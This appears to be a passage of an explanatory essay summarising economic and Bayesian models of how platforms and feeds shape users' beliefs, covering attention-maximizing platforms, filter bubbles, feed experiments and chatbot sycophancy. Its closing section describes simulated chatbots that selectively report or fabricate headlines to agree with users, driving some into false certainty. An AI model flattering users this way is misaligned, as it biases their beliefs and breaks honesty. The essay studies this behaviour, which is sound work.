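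Krueger argues that someone who did this to her on purpose would be manipulating her. An informed user has some protection, because she knows how the sender selects his reports. If he reports on B only when the report would lead her to the worse option, she can infer from receiving a report that she should stay with B. The trick works reliably only on a user who has a false model of the sender. An informed user can still suffer the same loss by bad luck, when a sender with no such plan has data on only one option.

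### A platform that profits from attention

These users got their information without spending any time on it. On most online platforms, a user has to spend time to get information, and she decides when to stop. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) work out what a platform will show a Bayesian user if it profits from each additional unit of her attention. Unlike the prosecutor, the platform doesn't care what she decides. It knows her preferences exactly and can give her any true information in any sequence. She knows how it selects what she sees.

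The user wants information to make a decision. She can leave at any time and act on what she believes by then. Staying lowers her payoff at a constant rate, which represents the value of what else she could be doing minus whatever she enjoys about the platform. She can absorb only a limited amount of information per unit of time.

In the numerical example, the user chooses between two actions and initially gives each a 50% chance of being right. The right action gives her a utility of 1 and the wrong one −1, and each unit of time she spends lowers her utility by 2. The platform shows her a stream of irrelevant content and, at a random moment, a signal that points to the right action with probability p. Her belief stays at 50% until the signal arrives, because its timing doesn't depend on which action is right.

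If signals arrive at an average rate of α per unit of time, the limit on what she can absorb is

α × [H(½) − H(p)] ≤ 1

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain she still is when her belief is p. Signals can be frequent or precise, but not both. If the platform uses her full capacity, the average wait, 1/α, equals H(½) − H(p). The value of staying is then

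V(p) = (2p − 1) − 2 × [H(½) − H(p)]

The term 2p − 1 is her expected payoff from acting on the signal, and the rest is what she loses by waiting for it. If she leaves at once, she has to guess, and her expected payoff is 0.

| | Signals best for her | Rarer, more decisive signals | Platform's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her certainty when she acts | 73% | 92% | 92.4% |
| Average wait | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
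| Expected payoff from her choice | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Cost of waiting | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Value of staying | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0 |

The platform's best strategy holds her attention almost four times as long as the signals she would have picked, but leaves her exactly as well off as if she had decided at once with no information. Hébert and Zhong prove that the second result holds beyond this example, for any finite number of states and actions, as long as the platform can hold her attention at all.

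### Why she stays

With the rarer signals, waiting is worth only 0.02 more than leaving, but that is enough to keep her waiting. The time she has already spent doesn't affect the comparison, because until a signal comes she has the same belief and the same prospects as when she started. If it made sense to start, it makes sense to go on. At the platform's exact optimum she is indifferent between staying and leaving, and the model assumes that she stays. The platform could ensure this by accepting slightly less of her attention.

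The user's right to leave ensures that she doesn't expect to do worse than she would without the platform, but it doesn't guarantee her any share of the information's value. To get more, she would need a better alternative, such as a rival platform, and the model has none. She can't gain by skimming either, since she would spend the same time and learn less.

Unlike the prosecutor, the platform does not need commitment. It never has to promise the user more than the minimum, so it never makes a promise it would later want to break. A platform that already knows the right answer has no reason to reveal it immediately, because the user would then leave.

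Hébert and Zhong trace the problem to the form of payment. If the user could pay money, the platform would send the signals that suit her best, because she would pay the most for those. A monopolist could then charge her up to 0.24, again leaving her with no net gain, but she would wait only 0.11 units of time rather than 0.42.

### Why she ends up more certain than she wanted to be

The platform profits from the information she absorbs, and the more she absorbs, the further her belief moves. She would have acted at 73%, since more certainty was not worth the wait, but the platform makes her wait for 92.4% by not offering anything weaker. In general, it gives her the information she would choose for herself if she valued her time less. In the example, she would choose the same signals if she valued a unit of time at about 0.8 instead of 2.

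Hébert and Zhong loosely compare this to going down a rabbit hole. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because rabbit holes are known for leading to false beliefs, and this user's extreme beliefs are well founded. When she is 92% sure, she is right 92% of the time. Hébert and Zhong also call the effect belief polarization, by which they mean a single user's certainty rather than disagreement between users.

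A user whose belief starts at 40% can swing to 60% and back several times before a decisive signal arrives. Hébert and Zhong call these intermediate messages suspensive, because they leave her at least as uncertain as she was at the start. The platform cannot lead her gradually towards one answer, since she would leave as soon as she was sure enough for her own purposes. It has to take her past that point in one jump. Hébert and Zhong conclude that such a platform will favour articles with extreme or sensational claims over more nuanced ones, because extreme claims change a reader's mind either a great deal or not at all.

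### When she keeps some of the gain

The result depends on the platform being free to send any signal. If the user's beliefs can only move gradually, perhaps because no single article is decisive, she would have to pass through 73% to reach 92%, and she leaves at 73%. The platform can then do no better than send the signals she would have chosen, and she keeps the whole 0.24. If a single message can move her by up to 10 percentage points, she can't end up more than about 83% sure. This protection is weaker with more than two possible states, because the platform can then also move her beliefs in directions that bring her no closer to leaving.

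She can also come out ahead if she places a low value on her time. Hébert and Zhong assume that learning the whole truth would take so long that she would rather learn nothing. In the example, it would take 0.69 units of time on average. She values each unit at 2, so that time is worth 1.39 to her, while the truth is worth only 1. If she valued each unit at 1 instead, the platform could run out of things to tell her while she was still 0.31 ahead.

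Removing the limit on what she can absorb does not help her. She would then most like to hear the answer immediately, which would be worth 1 to her. A platform that maximizes her time on the site instead makes her wait half a unit of time on average, which lowers her payoff by 1, so she again gains nothing. The outcome is less clear if each additional moment on the site burdens her more than the last. Hébert and Zhong can extend their result to that case only under strong symmetry assumptions. The platform then has to use less decisive signals as time goes on.

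A real platform doesn't know each user's preferences exactly, but Feng, Tang and Xu (2022) show in *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* that this may protect her only temporarily. In their model, a platform recommends videos to a stream of users who all have the same tastes, which the platform doesn't know. If it knew them, it would treat users as the prosecutor treated the judge, mixing just enough poor videos in with the good ones to leave a user indifferent between watching a recommended video and skipping it.

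The platform can learn almost the same policy by observing whether people watch. It searches cautiously because it gets no views when users ignore a recommendation, but loses only a few when its recommendations are slightly too selective. If it knows how users rank the videos, but not how strongly they prefer one to another, its total loss from learning grows extremely slowly with the number of users. Squaring that number adds only a fixed amount to the bound that Feng and colleagues prove. However, the users in this model are all alike. If their tastes varied and the platform had to use one policy for everyone, some users would presumably still gain.

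### Manipulation or hard bargaining?

The user in Hébert and Zhong's model is closer to the truth than she would be without the platform, and no worse off. She knows how the platform selects what it shows her, and it has not interfered with her reasoning. The platform has therefore not manipulated her by the four tests, and it looks more like a monopolist charging the highest price a customer will pay.

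Another application of the model supports this view. Hébert and Zhong replace the user with a student who cares only about passing a test, and the platform with a teacher who wants her to learn as much as possible. The teacher's best strategy is the same as the platform's. He teaches only what is relevant to the test, but in more depth than the student would choose, and leaves her indifferent between studying and not studying. Few people would call him manipulative. If the platform is doing something worse, the reason must be its motives or its obligations to the user.

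The user is 0.24 worse off than she would be with a platform that served her interests. Whether she can complain about that may well depend on what she was entitled to expect from the platform. Readers don't expect a magazine to get to the point as fast as possible. But a doctor who dragged out a diagnosis to sell more appointments would be abusing his patient's trust, even if she was still glad to have seen him. A chatbot that presents itself as the user's assistant is more like the doctor than the magazine.

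It is harder to say whether the doctor's abuse of trust is also manipulation, a concept that Cohen suspects no definition can capture.

The case against the platform is much stronger if the user misjudges what the information is worth. Hébert and Zhong note that their mathematics also works if she values information because of a mistake. The platform then reduces the gain she perceives to zero, and her real gain is negative. Suppose she believes the stakes are 1 and −1 when they are really half that. She is free to leave at any time but sees no reason to, so she still waits 0.42 units of time. Waiting lowers her utility by 0.85, while the information is worth only 0.42 to her.

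## Do filter bubbles and polarization arise when every user is Bayesian?

A filter bubble is a feed that fits a person's existing views so closely that she rarely meets any others. The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term in 2011, and many people blame filter bubbles for political polarization. The usual explanation is that people enjoy having their opinions confirmed and platforms profit from this. That explanation doesn't apply to Bayesian users, but economists who have modelled platforms with such users find that filter bubbles can still form, and that what a platform shows users depends largely on why they use it.

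Polarization can mean at least three things. Content is polarized if people on opposite sides see different material. Beliefs are polarized if opinions are far apart or moving further apart. Networks are segregated, often called an echo chamber, if people hear mostly from others like themselves. Any of these can occur without the others. Two people can read opposing newspapers for years without changing their minds, or read the same newspaper and draw opposite conclusions. Counting the outlets people read can also mislead, because partisans can pick items that suit them from a wide variety of sources, as *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) argues.

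Some disagreement is harmless. Suppose many people give a vaccine a 50% chance of being safe, and each reads one headline of the kind described in the first section. If the vaccine is safe, about 60% of them raise their estimate to 60% and the rest lower theirs to 40%. They now disagree although nobody has misled them, and further headlines would bring their estimates back together near the truth. Disagreement is more worrying if people see the same evidence and their beliefs move apart.

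### How the same evidence can drive two Bayesians apart

Two Bayesians cannot move in opposite directions if they differ only in how probable they think a claim is. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If two people agree on it, the evidence D makes both of them more confident in H or both less confident, whatever their priors.

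This changes if the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact they disagree about. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give an example about whether the death penalty deters crime. Alice and Bob agree that research tends to get the right answer if most experts are right. They also agree that if most experts are wrong, the experts' bias distorts the research, and a study is equally likely to come out either way. The probability that a study finds a deterrent effect is therefore as follows.

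| | Most experts believe in deterrence | Most experts do not |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It does not deter | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 to deterrence but only 0.2 to most experts believing in it. Bob's probabilities are reversed. Both therefore suspect that the experts are wrong.

They now read two studies, one that finds a deterrent effect and one that doesn't. The probability of this pair, in this order, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they are right, so the mixed evidence makes both readers more suspicious of the experts. Alice thinks the experts are sceptics, so her belief that the death penalty deters rises from 0.80 to 0.88, while Bob thinks they are believers, so his falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

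Alice and Bob diverge only after seeing both studies. The favourable study alone raises Alice's belief to 0.93 and Bob's to 0.33. The unfavourable study then lowers both, but Bob's falls much further.

More evidence may not make Alice and Bob agree. If studies keep splitting evenly, Alice's belief approaches 0.94 and Bob's approaches 0.06. By then both are sure that the experts are wrong, but they cannot tell from the studies in which direction, because wrongly sceptical experts and wrongly convinced ones produce the same mixture of results.

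Jern and colleagues built this example to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies and both groups became more convinced of their original view. They claim only that this result does not prove the participants irrational, not that the participants reasoned like Alice and Bob. The effect does not require carefully chosen numbers. Jern and colleagues simulated pairs of Bayesians with random probabilities, using three structures in which a background fact affects what the evidence means. The two people's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials.

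They also tested the idea on 417 people, who had to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had. Participants saw how common four diseases were and then received two contradictory test results. For one group, the frequencies made one of the results much more believable, so a Bayesian would become more certain of her first diagnosis. Among those reminded that the two tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. People thus shifted in the Bayesian direction, but many did not follow Bayes' rule.

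### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to be polarized

Bayes plausibility still applies to Alice. Before she reads the two studies, she thinks there is a 30% chance that both are favourable, which would raise her belief to 0.96, a 40% chance that they are mixed, which would raise it to 0.88, and a 30% chance that both are unfavourable, which would lower it to 0.54. Weighted by their chances, these beliefs average to 0.80, her prior, so the studies may make her belief more extreme, but she can't expect them to raise it on average.

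The philosopher Kevin Dorst considers the predictability of polarization a serious problem for Bayesian explanations of it. In *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, he observes that people sort themselves into like-minded places, professions and social circles, and can often predict how their opinions will drift as a result. A standard Bayesian who could predict the drift would already have changed her mind. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that differences in background beliefs, or in whom people trust, do not solve this problem. He thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

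His objection doesn't rule out Alice and Bob, because neither could have predicted that the evidence would be mixed. It does apply if they know that someone will choose the evidence for them. Suppose a platform always picks one study from each side, from a large pool with plenty of both. If Alice and Bob mistake this for a random pair, they move to 0.88 and 0.12. If they know the platform's rule, they learn nothing from the mixture and stay at 0.80 and 0.20. A deliberately balanced feed can therefore polarize Bayesian users who don't know how it was selected.

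### Learning whom to trust

The background fact in dispute is often the reliability of a source. If two people each give a claim a probability of 0.5 and a website then endorses it, the one who thinks the website is right 70% of the time moves to 0.7, while the one who thinks it is wrong 70% of the time moves to 0.3.

People can learn from experience which sources to trust, but they need something to check the sources against. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (2024), a user compares a source's reports with her own reasoning, such as what she infers from the local weather when the topic is global warming. She knows that her reasoning is unreliable, and she is Bayesian except that she wrongly believes it is unbiased.

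A small bias can then have a large effect. Suppose that, across many topics, her own conclusions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative position, and that the conservative position has no correlation with the truth. A perfectly accurate source would have a correlation of 0.1 with her conclusions. A source that only repeats the conservative position has a correlation of 0.05. She attributes the agreement to accuracy and concludes that the source's reports have a correlation of 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 with the truth, when the real figure is zero. If she could find out less for herself, an even smaller bias would have the same effect.

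Gentzkow and colleagues find that access to diverse sources need not help a user who judges them all by the same biased standard, and can make things worse. This user is not an informed Bayesian, because her model of her own reasoning is false. But they also cite work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz in which tiny differences in priors about how sources behave leave fully Bayesian people with large and lasting disagreements. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* describes simulations by Olsson in which ideally rational inquirers, who adjust their trust in sources and in each other, polarize by talking among themselves.

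A user who doesn't know which sources are accurate may also have a good reason to prefer those that agree with her. *Optimal Echo Chambers* (Martinez and Tenev, 2020) starts from the fact that inaccurate sources are more likely to be far from the truth, and so also far from any sensible estimate of it. Suppose a user's estimate of some quantity is 0, with a variance of 1. Half of all sources are good, with an error variance of 1, half are poor, with an error variance of 25, and all the distributions are normal. A report of 0 then has a 78% chance of coming from a good source, but a report of 5 has only a 1% chance. The report of 5 therefore raises her estimate by only about 0.2, while a report of 2 raises it by about 0.6. If she can choose which range of reports to sample, she may do best to ignore the distant ones.

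Martinez and Tenev conclude that an echo chamber can make people's beliefs more accurate and more alike, and that forcing a wider range of views on people can backfire. Their argument holds even without a platform. It depends on people having reasonable priors, because someone whose estimate is far from the truth will dismiss good sources too.

### Users who read in order to decide

A platform also selects content to serve its own purposes. *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news* (Wu, 2022) shows that a platform that earns money from clicks will challenge its readers' views rather than flatter them, if the readers are rational and want to make a good decision.

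In Wu's example, a reader must vote for the more competent of two parties, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the left-wing party is better. Half of news sources lean left and half lean right. A source always praises the party it leans toward when that party is better, and does so three quarters of the time when it is worse. The platform knows her views but not which party is better. It shows her a headline that praises one party. To find out who published the article, she has to click, which takes some effort.

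A headline that praises the left is useless to her, because she will still vote for the left whoever turns out to have written it. A headline that praises the right probably comes from a right-wing source supporting its own side, but it could come from a left-wing source, which praises the right only when the right really is better. She gives the right a 20% chance of being better, and in that case one in five articles praising it comes from a left-wing source. The article therefore has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of rightly changing her vote, so clicking raises her chance of voting correctly from 80% to 84%. The platform shows her news that goes against her bias to get the click.

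The user in Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh's *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) also knows the platform's algorithm. As in Hébert and Zhong's model, she wants to make a correct decision, but the platform profits from her time. The platform commits to a plan for releasing information, and its prior can openly differ from hers. In many cases the platform does best by confirming her bias first, which Saeedi and colleagues call catering to the bias.

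This is because each side thinks the deal favors it. Suppose the user gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and the platform gives it 0.4. The platform promises to tell her soon if the claim is true. She thinks there is an 80% chance that this will save her a long wait, so she stays. The platform thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will have to keep the promise and lose her early. The politician in the second section used the same kind of bet to motivate the bureaucrat.

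The user eventually learns whether the claim is true, so this is less like a filter bubble than it sounds. The platform confirms the claim only if it is true, so she grows less sure of it while no confirmation arrives. If the platform would by now have confirmed half of all true claims, its silence lowers her belief from 0.8 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67.

Saeedi and colleagues also compare personalized news with news that everyone sees. If a platform must show two kinds of users the same news, it can't keep both as uncertain as it would like, so it has to release information faster. It may also let one kind leave half-informed to keep the other. With personalized news, users wait longer but leave only when they know the truth. In numerical comparisons, beliefs polarize somewhat in both cases, and not clearly more with personalization.

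### Users who want approval

People also use platforms to share things and be liked for it. In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius's *A Model of Online Misinformation* (2023), users see an article and choose whether to share it, ignore it or publicly object to it. They like sharing true articles and having others share them further, but dislike spreading falsehoods and being called out for it. The users are fully Bayesian and know how the algorithm connects people. To maximize shares, the platform can decide, for each article, who will see it after whom.

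Whether it mixes people with different politics depends on how reliable the article is. Suppose a true article supports the correct side of a political question 80% of the time, and a misleading one 20% of the time. One reader thinks the article's side has an 80% chance of being correct, and another thinks it has a 20% chance. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities that the article is true.

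| | Reader who leans towards its message | Reader who leans against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable kind of article (90% are true) | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unreliable kind of article (30% are true) | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Both readers will probably accept the reliable article, so the platform gets the most shares by connecting everyone. The second reader would object to the unreliable article, and the first might not share it if he expected those objections. If the platform keeps the two apart, it loses part of the audience but removes the threat of criticism. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if the platform can identify users' politics precisely enough, its best choice switches abruptly at a certain level of reliability. Below that level, it divides users into two groups with no links between them, and above it, it links everybody. The level is higher when users are more polarized to begin with or the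 article is more divisive.

These users understand the platform correctly, and they share doubtful articles because they know they are in a bubble. Their knowledge also complicates regulation. If a regulator removes some of the misinformation, Bayesian users trust the remaining articles more, so a doubtful article that the regulator misses may spread further.

In *Feed for Good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024), echo chambers arise for a different reason. Users choose rationally what to post, but they scroll automatically. After reading each post, they continue with a probability that depends on how much they enjoyed it, and they enjoy agreement. They also want to learn something for a later decision, such as whether to get vaccinated, but this doesn't affect how long they scroll. A platform that wants them to read as many posts as possible therefore has no reason to help them learn.

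The platform fills users' feeds with posts from people more similar to them than they would like. As the platform grows, it can find even closer matches for each user. Users learn little from people so similar to them because their errors are correlated. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging the estimates reduces the error variance by only 2.5%, compared with 50% if the errors are independent. On a very large platform, users learn almost nothing. The user in Hébert and Zhong's model would leave such a platform because it offers her no information worth waiting for, but users in this model don't decide whether to stay.

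### Users who want something they will like

Recommendations for films, music and shopping may lead users to try more varied items. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models users who don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. Trying one also teaches them something about similar items. Each time, they choose the untried item that looks best.

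Their small example has four items arranged in a ring. A user expects a value of 0 from each, tries one, and finds that it is worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each of its two neighbours and 0.125 from the item opposite, so she tries a neighbour next. If the first item had been worth −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from the item opposite, which favours the item opposite. But she is also less certain about that item, with a variance of 15/16 compared with 3/4 for each neighbour. If she dislikes risk enough, she will choose a neighbour even after a bad experience, so a filter bubble can form without a recommendation algorithm.

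The recommender in this model knows the part of each item's value that is common to all users, and tells them. This gives a user reason to try distant items, so her choices become more varied. But all users get the same information, so their choices also become more alike. Aridor and colleagues developed the model to explain data on film viewing, in which people's choices narrowed over time even without recommendations and narrowed less with them. They also find that more varied consumption doesn't always leave users better off.

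Ron Berman and Zsolt Katona, in *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks*, also let users decide how many people to follow, and let those people decide how much effort to put into their posts. An algorithm that matches posts to tastes would make content more polarized if nobody changed their behaviour, but users who can rely on an algorithm to sort their feeds become less selective and follow more people, which can offset the effect. An algorithm that filters perfectly by taste still creates a bubble if good posts take little effort to produce, while one that promotes quality increases the number of connections and reduces polarization. Berman and Katona conclude that curation doesn't inevitably produce filter bubbles.

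### Why the models disagree

| Model | What users want | What the platform or algorithm pursues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | To vote correctly | Clicks | News against the user's bias |
| Saeedi and colleagues | To decide correctly and soon | Time | Often confirmation first, and eventually the truth |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | To share true articles and avoid criticism | Shares | Segregated networks for unreliable articles |
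| Risco and Lleonart-Anguix | Agreement while scrolling, knowledge afterwards | Posts read | Too many similar views |
| Aridor and colleagues | Items they will enjoy | Informing users about quality | More variety for each user, less between users |
| Berman and Katona | Good posts that suit their taste | A match in taste, or quality | A bubble with some algorithms but not others |

The user's motive accounts for most of the differences. Information is valuable to a user making a decision only if it might change her mind, so she gains nothing from a feed that only confirms her views, though such a feed is useful to someone who wants approval or entertainment.

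Even for users who want to decide well, the better source depends on exactly what they are choosing. Wu keeps the parties and news sources the same and changes the reader's task. A left-wing reader who has to subscribe to one source before seeing any headlines should pick the left-wing one, which gives her an 85% chance of voting correctly, while the right-wing one leaves her at 80%. Only praise for the right from a left-wing source would change her vote, and she needs the subscription to see it. She also prefers the left-wing source if she just wants the outlet most likely to give her conclusive proof, because she expects the proof to favour the left.

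Users can end up in a filter bubble even when they know how the platform selects content. Both Wu's readers and the users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model know this, but only Wu's readers get opposing views. Knowing the algorithm does help protect users' beliefs, because informed users discount one-sided content. A platform may therefore segregate an informed user without making her more extreme, while a naive user with the same feed would mistake the selection for a fair sample.

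The platform's goal also matters. A platform paid by the click has to offer the reader something that might change her decision now. A platform paid for her time can offer to settle the question later, and it gives up the least by promising the answer that she expects but the platform doesn't.

### What happens on real feeds

Wu cites a study by Flaxman and co-authors in which about 18% of the political news that people reached through an aggregator came from the opposing side, compared with about 2.5% of what they read by going directly to news sites. This difference fits the contrast between clicking on headlines and subscribing to a source. But people who use aggregators may differ from those who don't, so the figures don't show that the aggregator caused the variety. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a more direct comparison, using data from a Dutch newspaper,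 in which a personalized algorithm based on the choices of similar readers offered the widest range of topics of the methods tested. This result is closer to the prediction of Aridor and colleagues than to Pariser's.

Experiments that switch an algorithm off have mostly found little effect on beliefs. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. This changed the political content those users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

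Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching off an algorithm might not undo its effects. In summer 2023 they paid US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to people's political attitudes, but those who switched the other way moved to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations.

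The asymmetry probably arises because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching it off. If so, we can learn little from the earlier experiments about how these algorithms affect new users.

However, X's algorithm does not seem to have produced a filter bubble in the usual sense. It promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and the average opinion moved in one direction. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in which party people supported or in affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The users could still have been Bayesian despite the shift. A Bayesian's beliefs should stay the same on average over all the ways the world might be, but these users all lived through the same summer, and the algorithm may have shown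 them different facts about it. The shift is harder to explain if they knew which way the algorithm leaned, because they would then have discounted what it showed them.

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control over the feed. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024) found that participants preferred to follow people who agreed with them, but followed people with more varied beliefs when the recommendations were more varied. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) used a larger experiment to measure how the selection of posts affects beliefs. First, 497 Americans voted on short posts about six topics. Then 995 other participants gave their opinions before and after seeing three posts on each topic. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether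 religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions that later events would settle, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

One group saw the posts that people on their own side of politics had upvoted most, which imitates a personalized feed. These participants reached less consensus and made less accurate predictions than those who saw any of the other four selections, including a random one. Yet they rated the posts they saw as the most insightful.

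The alternative feeds that Burton and colleagues hoped would do better had mixed results. Posts that both sides had upvoted about equally led to more consensus than the personalized feed in 65% of comparisons, but beat random posts in only 35%. Posts that the other side liked and one's own side tended to pass over improved individual accuracy more than the personalized feed in 72% of comparisons. But they usually did worse than a feed of the posts with the most votes, up or down, which participants found the least civil and most emotional. The results also varied greatly by topic. The researchers calculated these percentages by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 from about 200 people per feed, so the 10,000 groups for each feed are weaker evidence of how other people would respond than their number might suggest.

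A Bayesian who knew she was seeing her own side's three favourite posts would also know that the other side had favourites, and would hardly change her mind. Participants in the personalized group may have failed to correct for the selection because they didn't know how the experimenters had chosen the posts, or they may have known or guessed and been swayed anyway. Telling a random half of them how the selection worked would help distinguish these explanations.

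## What happens when a Bayesian user misjudges how a chatbot selects its answers?

The people who saw their own side's favourite posts may have gone wrong only because they didn't know how the experimenters had picked the posts. A chatbot can mislead a Bayesian user in the same way, but it also selects its answers in response to what she has just said. If she doesn't realise that it tends to agree with her, she mistakes its agreement for independent evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) contrast this sycophancy with hallucination, which introduces falsehoods. Sycophancy can mislead even with true statements, by biasing which ones the user sees.

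### A conversation in four steps

Chandra and colleagues built their model to explain cases like Eugene Torres's. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by AI, has documented almost 300 such cases.

In the model's vaccine example, the vaccine is safe and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

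1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she gives "dangerous" a probability of 30%, she says "dangerous" in 30% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks at two new headlines. As in the first section, each is favourable with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one headline.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

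An impartial chatbot reports one of the two headlines at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever would most raise a trusting user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated. The fabricating version invents a headline if necessary, while the factual version must choose between the two real ones, even when neither supports her opinion. The chatbot is sycophantic in a share π of rounds and impartial in the rest. It has no goal of convincing her that the vaccine is dangerous, and it cannot determine whether that is true.

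Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user was ever at least 99% sure of the falsehood, even if she later recovered. They chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily, but report that the pattern of results does not depend strongly on them.

### Users who trust the chatbot

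The naive user believes that the chatbot is always impartial, so each headline multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has seen twelve more unfavourable headlines than favourable ones. It is easy to calculate how often this happens within 100 rounds.

| Chatbot | Chance of a catastrophic spiral for a naive user |
|---|---|
| Always impartial | 0.7% |
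| Always sycophantic, but factual | 15% |
| Always reports a random invention | 23% |
| Always sycophantic, and fabricates | 50% |

The last figure matches the one Chandra and colleagues report from their simulations. A chatbot that always invents support gives the user no information about the vaccine, so she is as likely to become sure of the falsehood as of the truth. The outcome depends heavily on her first statement. If she happens to begin with "dangerous", she has about a 74% chance of becoming convinced that the vaccine is dangerous.

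Chandra and colleagues included the random inventor to separate sycophancy from unreliability. Random inventions can also lead the user to a false conviction, but they don't follow the user's opinion, so nothing reinforces an early mistake. At every level of π above zero, the sycophantic fabricator caused significantly more catastrophic spirals than the random one. Even at π = 0.1, both the fabricating and factual sycophants did worse than an impartial chatbot.

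### When every headline is true

A factual chatbot can skew the evidence a user sees over 100 rounds, even though every headline it reports is true. Suppose the vaccine is safe but the user says "dangerous". An impartial chatbot would then report an unfavourable headline 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two headlines is unfavourable, which happens 64% of the time, by the same calculation as for the chatbot that looked for favourable headlines in the first section. If the vaccine really is dangerous, the figure is 84%.

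| After she says "dangerous" | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Correct weight | Weight the naive user gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot supports her | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.3 to 1 for "dangerous" | 1.5 to 1 |
| Chatbot contradicts her | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 to 1 for "safe" | 1.5 to 1 |

The naive user gives too much weight to the chatbot's agreement and too little to its disagreement. The chatbot can disagree with her only if both headlines were favourable. In 25 rounds in which she says "dangerous", it will typically support her 16 times and contradict her 9 times. If she starts from even odds, she ends up with odds of 17 to 1 that the vaccine is dangerous. A user who saw the same messages but knew the chatbot's rule would end up with odds of 19 to 1 that it is safe.

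An impartial chatbot would typically have shown 15 favourable headlines and 10 unfavourable ones, leaving its user at less than 8 to 1 for "safe". A Bayesian who knows for certain that her chatbot is a factual flatterer therefore learns faster from it than from an impartial one, so the harm comes from misjudging how the chatbot selects what it shows.

The naive user doesn't always spiral, because she sometimes says "safe" and the chatbot then looks for favourable headlines. With a fully sycophantic factual chatbot, the messages move her towards the truth on average as long as she gives "safe" a probability above about 29%. Below that, she says "dangerous" so often that the messages move her further from the truth.

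Such a tipping point exists only if the chatbot is sycophantic enough. For the factual version, π must exceed 5/12, or about 42%. Below that threshold, a naive user can still pass 99% by bad luck, but the evidence will eventually correct her. For the fabricating version, the threshold is only 1/6. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025, based on measurements by Fanous and co-authors. That range is above both thresholds, but it may be too high as an estimate of harmful agreement. Batista and Griffiths report that the same measurements found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

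The factual flatterer passes the truth test when compared with no chatbot, but not when compared with an impartial one. Without a chatbot, the naive user would have stayed at 50%. With the factual flatterer, she ends up close to certain of the truth about 85% of the time in the long run, so her beliefs are more accurate on average, though much less accurate than if she had asked an impartial chatbot. The fabricator fails the test in both comparisons because it leaves her beliefs less accurate than either alternative would.

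### Users who suspect sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then simulate an informed user, who knows how the chatbot selects its answers when it is sycophantic but not how often it is sycophantic. She initially considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, and after each message she revises her beliefs about both the vaccine and the chatbot.

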